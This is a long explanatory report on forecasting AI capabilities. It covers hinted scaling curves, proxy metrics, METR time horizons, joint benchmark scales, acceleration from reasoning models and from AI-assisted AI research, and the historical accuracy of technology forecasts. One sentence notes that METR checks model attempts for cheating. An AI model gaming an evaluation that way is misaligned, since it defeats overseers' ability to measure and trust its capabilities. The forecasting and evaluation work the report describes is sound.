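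Without hints, the models look the same. With a full hint, their log odds are −2, 0 and 2, so a forecaster can see that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 and can reject the curve that adds 6. Comparing hint levels shows that a full hint adds 10 to the log odds. Without it, the largest model's log odds would be −8, and three more tenfold increases in compute would raise them to −2, a score of 12%.

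This calculation assumes that each bit of hint is worth the same amount, even at low levels where the scores are too small to measure. That was roughly true in the real data, but the largest departures for the Delphi models were near the floor, where the assumption matters most.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with Delphi models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, models trained with up to 10²² operations scored close to zero, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A hinted curve with logit mixing, fitted only to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted that score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. In the terms used earlier, the rise was unforecastable from its own trend but predictable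 from other evidence from the same small models.

They also compared it with a two-step forecast, which first predicts how much probability the model will give to worked solutions and then converts this into a score. When fitted only to the small models, this forecast predicted almost no improvement and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but small errors in the first step still caused large errors in the predicted score. A developer training the strongest model in the world would have no stronger models to add.

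Masking and truncation don't need a teacher, so the researchers could apply them to post-trained families as well as Delphi, averaging the forecasts from the two methods. The tests for the post-trained families were AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The median error across families and benchmarks was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. The most extreme case was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on AIME. The ordinary curve, based on the two smallest models, predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored about 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points.

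### How far to trust the hinted forecasts

The main results leave out Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3 on HLE. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded a model family from a benchmark if all its models scored zero, because they considered the forecast trivial, or if all scored above zero, because one can then fit an ordinary curve to the scores. The smallest Qwen3 model scores 13% on AIME. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models all score between 2% and 4% on HLE, with no clear gain from size. An appendix charts the forecasts for all three cases.

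This selection makes sense for studying scores that rise from the floor, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which scores will rise. It also leaves out cases in which even the largest model fails, which are the ones that would reveal false alarms. A method that predicts a 20% score for a model that scores zero has made a serious error, and excluding such errors makes the method look better than it is.

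The Delphi result also depended on repeated training runs. For every amount of compute below 10²³ operations, the researchers averaged three models with different random seeds. Their logit-mixing forecasts, made from nine sets of smaller models, missed by 3.3 points on average. With only one seed for each amount of compute, the average error was 10.2 points. The largest model had a single run, so part of the remaining error may come from luck in that run.

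The other two kinds of hint were less reliable on Delphi when used alone. Beyond a tenfold increase in compute, masking gave forecasts much too low and truncation much too high. Averaging the two worked well because these errors largely cancelled, which may not happen with other models. The researchers also chose the shape of the curve after seeing how scores changed across all the models, including the largest. All their tests were therefore hindcasts, and a forecast registered before the target model is trained would be stronger evidence.

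Some ways of making a test easier can't help at all. Suppose the hint is that a computer replaces the model's answer with the correct one a share *H* of the time. Then

Score with hint = *H* + (1 − *H*) × score without hint

Every model that scores zero without the hint scores 50% at *H* = 0.5, however close it is to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the hinted score depends only on *H* and the unhinted score, a forecaster can calculate it from those two numbers, so measuring it adds no information. A useful hint has to separate models that get the same score without it.

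### Reading a model's probabilities

Researchers can also measure how well a weak model predicts an expert's solution, rather than asking it to solve the problem. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) do this with solutions written by a person or a stronger AI. For each token in the solution, they record how much probability the model gave it, how highly the model ranked it and how uncertain the model's prediction was. A model that can't find a solution by itself may still give a high probability to the expert's next step when shown the previous ones.

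They turned these records into 80 *proxy metrics*, which differ in what they measure and which tokens they weight most heavily. They tested the metrics by ranking 18 models on hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. A weighted combination of the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true scores, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The researchers had to learn the weights from known scores on other benchmarks, so the method relies on those benchmarks needing similar skills to the ones being predicted. In a separate test, they used proxy metrics from early in a training run to forecast scores after up to 18 times more compute, with about half the error of other methods.

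The results depend heavily on the details of the measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven very weak models by the plain probability they gave to worked solutions, and on HLE the order was no better than chance. There may not even be one correct order for such weak models. When the same seven were ranked by whether at least one of 50 attempts succeeded, the order had almost nothing in common with the order by average score.

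AI agents pose a further problem, because a base model often can't operate the tools a task requires. It may know how to fix a program and still score zero because it can't issue a valid command. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, take a successful attempt by a stronger model and rerun the program's tests after every change to the code to find the step at which the tests first pass. They then show a base model everything before that step and measure how much probability it gives to the successful change, whether it can pick that change out from ones that failed, and whether it can write a working change itself.

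The researchers did this for ten base models whose developers had also released post-trained versions. All three measures ranked the base models in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. The base models' HumanEval scores correlated at −0.39 with the same results. Forecasting HumanEval accurately, as OpenAI did, would therefore have helped little in predicting which of these models would make the best programming agent. However, the new measures predict only the models' order, not their scores or how much compute a model needs before it succeeds.

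### How often the curves fail

Ordinary extrapolation often fails even when models score above zero. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found a straight-line relationship between task scores and a simple transformation of the model's loss on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or varied too much to show a clear pattern.

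A good fit in one experiment didn't guarantee a good fit in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on ten shared tasks, and the pattern changed on three of them. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one set but followed a clean curve in the other. The two experiments differed in the number of answer options and in other details of the models and tests. In another case, there seemed to be no trend only because the models' losses were too similar.

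The 39% is how often a straight-line relationship fits, not how often forecasts succeed in general. Some of the jumps might fit an S-shaped curve instead, although that curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat end. The researchers say that better techniques may make these relationships more reliable. Still, a forecaster who assumed without checking that a new task would follow a straight line would often have been wrong.

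The choice of tasks matters too. None of the 46 required a model to write out its own solution. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting those probabilities separately and found some signs that this might be possible. GSM8K and AIME avoid the problem because they don't list options, and van Adrichem and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from HLE. So the success of hinted curves on these tests doesn't show that the curves would work on multiple-choice tests.

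More controlled studies have had smaller errors. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained their own models with a consistent recipe and fitted a formula much like OpenAI's to 12 benchmarks. They used only results at least five points above chance, so their method can't predict when an ability will first appear. For *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of earlier training runs. It forecasts a new run's later scores from the scores in the first fifth of the run and the probabilities the model being trained gives to individual words in a sample of text.

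| Study | Forecast | Increase in compute | Error (percentage points) | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7-fold | 2.0 on average, 5.6 on GSM8K | 2.5 on average, 8.1 on GSM8K |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks | Up to 5-fold | 2.0 on average | 3.6 on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Delphi on GSM8K, with a teacher | 1,000-fold | Less than 3 | 13 |

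A small error can be unimpressive if scores hardly vary. Hu and colleagues compared their network with a standard S-shaped curve, which missed MMLU scores by 3.6 points on average. Always predicting the average score of earlier models would have missed by 3.9 points, so the curve did only slightly better, even though the researchers had given it the model's true future loss. Their network missed by 2.0 points. Its stated ranges were also close to calibrated, with the 80% ranges containing 77.6% of results.

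### What a forecaster needs

All these methods need an existing test, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Hints and proxy metrics also need worked solutions. For AIME and HLE, van Adrichem and colleagues got these solutions from much stronger AI models, and they used only the HLE questions for which they could generate a correct solution. To forecast when a model will solve problems that are still beyond every AI, developers need people to write the solutions, which isn't possible for problems that nobody has solved.

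The small models' results must also be a reliable basis for predicting the large model's. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. The scaling law was not visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. A developer who tunes the small models less carefully than the large one may therefore get a misleading curve. Even with good tuning, small errors grow as a forecaster extrapolates further.

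Changes in training recipe cause further errors. Hu and colleagues found that standard curves' errors were about four times as large on new model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Post-training can also add abilities that pretraining compute does not predict. Zhang and colleagues found that base models are close to the best post-trained models on knowledge tests, but far behind them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. A forecast based on one generation's post-training will be too low if the next generation's is better.

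People outside the laboratories often can't make these forecasts, because they need a series of models trained in the same way, with known compute, and developers rarely release one. Of the five families that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, only Delphi was designed for this purpose. OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training private, so nobody else could have repeated its HumanEval forecast. Outsiders also have to predict when a developer will train a model of a given size.

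## Trend lines in AI and where they changed

Outsiders rarely see a developer's small models, but they can test the models it releases. Most public trend lines in AI therefore plot results against release dates and leave out compute, data and training methods. Such a line is easy to extend, but it doesn't show when the factors driving the trend are changing.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

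For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

Chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *σ* is the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into a probability, *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of five hours, a model would complete 78% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 53 minutes.

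METR gives each model six attempts at every task and checks the results for cheating. The human completion times are averages over the people who succeeded, or experts' estimates where METR has no reliable timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested possibility that could still bend the trend.

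| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the width of that range to a shortage of very long tasks, and METR's November update added longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information for the GPT-6 Astra figure and also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

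### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join them into one long series. They assume that every model *m* has a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and that

Score = *σ*(*α*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A high slope means the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so scores climb from low to high over a small range of capability. The researchers fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both, because models in between share benchmarks with each of them. The formula contains no dates, so any trend over time comes from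 the scores.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's arbitrary units by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. A single score doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall score implied, while several Claude models did worse than theirs implied on a test that uses images.

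Capability on this scale tracks METR's results fairly well, with

Horizon in minutes = *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

An annual gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, doubling it every four months. Ho and colleagues extended the line to about 4.4 units by October 2028, which they convert to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, so the 17 weeks are probably round-the-clock weeks, which would be a year or more of ordinary working weeks.

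It is too early to check the forecast for 2028, but the rates behind such forecasts can already be tested. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out 470 days before METR's November update. Each rate, applied from that starting point, gives a different horizon for the date of the update.

| Rate | Forecast for November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days, the long-run rate as of 2025 | 11 hours |
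| Doubling every 135 days, the rate during 2025 | 26 hours |
| 0.55 capability units a year | 31 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days, METR's rate since 2024 | 89 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The joint scale came closest. The long-run rate was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the rate fitted to the most recent models was too high by a factor of two, even though METR had calculated it partly from models newer than GPT-5. These comparisons are not very precise, because METR changed its tasks during the period and GPT-6 Astra had come out some time before the update.

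Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that anyone can measure the size of such changes. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI illustrates the problem. The objection affects claims of gradual acceleration more than claims of sharp bends. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, so a slow acceleration may appear on one scale and not on another, but it cannot put a sharp corner into a straight line. If several measures bend sharply at the same date, the choice of units is unlikely to be the reason.

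### What a change of rate does to a forecast

The 210-day and 135-day doubling times come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, in which ryan_greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but had included no very large jumps. Over two years, a metric that doubles every 210 days grows 11-fold, and one that doubles every 135 days grows 42-fold. But the faster metric reaches 11-fold growth only about nine months sooner, after 469 days instead of 730.

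One can also ask how long the old rate would have taken to reach the new level. If the doubling time falls from *d*₁ to *d*₂, then after a time *t* the metric is ahead of its old trend by

Lead = *t* × (*d*₁/*d*₂ − 1)

| Time since the change | Growth at 210 days | Growth at 135 days | Forecast too low by a factor of | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 3 months |
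| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 6.5-fold | 2.0 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 42-fold | 3.8 | 13 months |
| 4 years | 124-fold | 1,800-fold | 15 | 27 months |

At this pace the metric would need 18 years to get ten years ahead, the smallest lead that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

A recent change of rate is also hard to detect. After six months the gap is a factor of 1.4, far smaller than the uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon they could detect a sudden doubling of the rate on their joint scale. With moderate noise, their method detected it within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the data sets that had none. If one period in five contains a real acceleration and the method detects every one, a reported acceleration still has only about a 40% chance of being real.

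In the historical scores, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling needed to trigger an alarm.

### Reasoning models

A *reasoning model* writes out its working at length before it answers. Its developers train it to do this well by rewarding correct answers, a method called *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

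Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models broke the trend. It uses four metrics: an index like the joint scale, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and scored each mainly on how well it predicted the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on every metric except WeirdML. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

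WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. The metrics that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not be general. It also cannot separate the effect of reasoning in its data from that of other changes in the same months, such as developers using more computing power when models answer questions.

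Reasoning models changed the rate of progress, but the initial jump in capability was small. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1 at its highest setting scored 2.28 that December. That gain took five and a half months and would have taken 16 at the rate before the break, so o1 was less than a year ahead of the trend, far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

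In the summer of 2024, forecasters had some evidence beyond the trend. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when a prompt tells them to work step by step. Training models to do this was an obvious thing to try, but nothing public showed how well it would work. When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts showing that the model's mathematics score rose steadily with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for thinking time. Forecasters then had a reason to expect faster progress as long as developers could keep increasing both.

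Missing this change caused only small forecasting errors at first. Ho and colleagues extended their trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible date, and the line only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The two separate lines in Epoch AI's test also benefit from data that nobody had in September 2024, when there were no earlier reasoning models to fit a line to.

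### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the software around a model can raise its score by about 30 points.

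A new benchmark that every model fails has no earlier rate of improvement, so even a rise from 1% to 79% in eight months is not enough to show a discontinuity.

Under the joint scale's formula, ordinary progress could produce such a rise. Going from 1% to 79% adds 5.9 to the log odds. At 0.55 units a year, capability grows by 0.37 units in eight months, so a benchmark with a slope of 16 would show this rise without any acceleration. If capability were growing twice as fast, a slope of 8 would be enough. On a benchmark with a slope of 16, scores go from 10% to 90% in about six months of normal progress.

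Nobody could have known the slope in March, because scores at the bottom of the benchmark's range provide almost no information about it. Ho and colleagues add that their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because nearly all the early scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who took the first results at face value would have expected progress to take longer than it did.

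The best related evidence for forecasting ARC-AGI-3 scores was the history of the earlier ARC tests. Scores on the original test rose from 5% to 87.5% within 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. These are only two cases, but they supported a forecast that ARC-AGI-3 scores would probably also rise from very low to high within a year or two. Without ARC-AGI-3 results on a joint scale, there is no basis for calling the rise in its scores either a discontinuity or a change of rate.

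### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In October, it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, but withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also found with AI.

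The seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000, provide a metric that nobody designed around these events. Mathematicians solved one of them in the next 26 years. Two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were then solved within about three months, which would have taken 52 years at the earlier rate.

A rate based on a single success is very uncertain. At the 95% confidence level, the record before September is compatible with anything from one solution every five years to one every thousand. But even at the fastest rate, two solutions represent about nine years of progress. Of the three candidates, this is the only one that plausibly counts as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

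Related metrics had been rising for some time, and growth in Epoch AI's combined mathematics index, which includes competition problems and FrontierMath, had already sped up by April. This gave people good reason to expect that AI would solve some open problems soon. But these tests consist of problems with known answers, and nobody knew how much harder the famous open problems were, so there was little basis for saying which open problems AI would solve.

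The dates also depended on how much OpenAI spent and when it published. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for a century. For the October papers, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and made progress on about 9% of them. If it had tried 400 problems with the same success rate, it would have made progress on around 37. Outsiders could not have predicted the jump in the number of solved problems without knowing how many the company would attempt.

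### The case for a plateau

These accelerations do not rule out a slowdown, because exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve look alike. METR rejected the S-curve partly because, when the data cover only the early part, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fitted METR's data just as well as continued exponential growth.

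They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its *inflection point*, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on June 6, 2025. They also built a second model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two parts:

Horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents ordinary training and the reasoning part represents the newer methods, and each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology takes off as the previous one levels off. Growth continues as long as new technologies keep arriving. In their fitted model, the base part reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened.

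The single S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm, so the average depends almost entirely on the newest models. A 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total squared error, while a tenfold error on an early model with a horizon of six seconds adds less than 1. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

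Later results contradict the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which was not in the data used to fit the curve, had a horizon of about five hours. For Opus 4.6, even the low end of METR's range is 5.3 hours.

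The two-part model did better for a while because it allowed growth until the middle of 2026. But the plateau had not appeared by November, when METR's horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early in the year, had estimated the same rate, up from threefold before 2024. It made the milder prediction that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November, but this prediction has another year to run.

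Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also made the plateau conditional on no further breakthrough as large as reasoning. This condition is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can later attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough.

The trend in ordinary pretraining may have changed, though Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had thought its best years were over. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examines data that OpenAI released on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The sample covers only one company's code, so the change may be smaller on other text. OpenAI published the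 figures only in the autumn, too late to help outside forecasters.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Trends can also break because AI systems start doing AI research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how far this had gone. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

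The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the joint capability scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw two possible reasons for the gap: the scale may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Readers cannot weigh the rest of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

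The same scores might show a jump instead of a faster rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of slope, but that its unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies that the step was modest, putting Mythos about half a year ahead of the earlier trend. The post extrapolated a 50% horizon of 87 hours for Mythos, which looks too high now that METR has put a later OpenAI model at about 40 hours.

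A faster rate does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives several other explanations for the speed-up in the spring. Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index, or it might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger. Models might also have been learning general skills that help with every long task. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a speed-up from catching up would end once the company had caught up, while feedback from AI research could grow stronger.

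Suppose AI has already raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate, a figure that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from METR's estimates. Suppose also that each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old rate, adds another 0.5 to that multiple.

| Years from now | Progress at the old rate | Progress at a steady 1.7 times | Progress with feedback |
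|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year's worth | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 | 11.8 |

In the first year, the columns for a steady pace and for feedback differ by about half a year of old-rate progress, too little to distinguish them reliably. By the third year, feedback has more than doubled the total. The 0.5 is invented, and nobody has measured the real value, which could be close to zero if improvements get harder to find or if researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

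Past scores are little help in estimating this number. Measures of how much AI helps researchers are more informative but easy to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true gain in staff productivity would not speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

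### Benchmarks and real work

All these trends measure performance on tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that they badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon estimated from a model's benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam also calculates that the best model anywhere had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work.

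Naam is probably right that the levels differ greatly. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result. It has found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's timings also come from people new to the material, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch AI's capability index.

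Naam lists three replies from critics, including that a capability index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons and that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could account for part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's work with the best model from any company, but it cannot explain the 33-fold gap, where the models match.

The remaining reply is that some real tasks are impossible for any model, perhaps because they need a file or permission the model lacks. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, whatever their length. A model must then succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On a curve with *β* = 0.8, this higher requirement makes the 80% horizon nearly six times shorter, although the model is no less able. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon at all. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a large part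 of the 33-fold gap, but hardly all of it unless their share is just under 20%.

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would matter less for extrapolating a trend than a growing one. If the horizon on real work is always shorter by the same factor, it still doubles at the same pace and reaches each length after a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay would be about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

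Other figures from OpenAI, however, suggest that the 50% horizon in real work is keeping pace with METR's benchmark. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On a curve with *β* = 0.8, this increase means the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's rate. The result depends on the assumed *β* and on only two dates, and Naam's comparison covers only four months. But if the 50% horizon is keeping pace while the 80% horizon falls behind, models are learning to do longer tasks faster than they are learning to do them reliably.

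## How accurate forecasters have been about technology and AI

People who fit the same trend line to the same data in the same way get the same forecast. They can then adjust it for things the line leaves out, such as a new training method or a chip shortage, but their adjustments may make the forecast worse. Checking this requires a record of what they predicted before the event. Researchers have scored predictions about technology in general from as early as 1890, while the useful records for AI benchmarks start in 2021.

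### Technology forecasts since 1890

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped at most a little, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

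In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate these forecasts. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

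*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

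The grantmaker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports on subjects ranging from population to spaceflight. The researchers could verify only 435 of them and dropped 12 of these as outliers. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17%.

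Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from works published in the 1990s, one of which was a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true.

| Study | Forecasts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process | Under half |
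| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Event falls within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts, 10 or more years ahead | Same 30% rule, or within the range if the forecast gave one | 36% |
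| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts | A working system exists anywhere by the deadline, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

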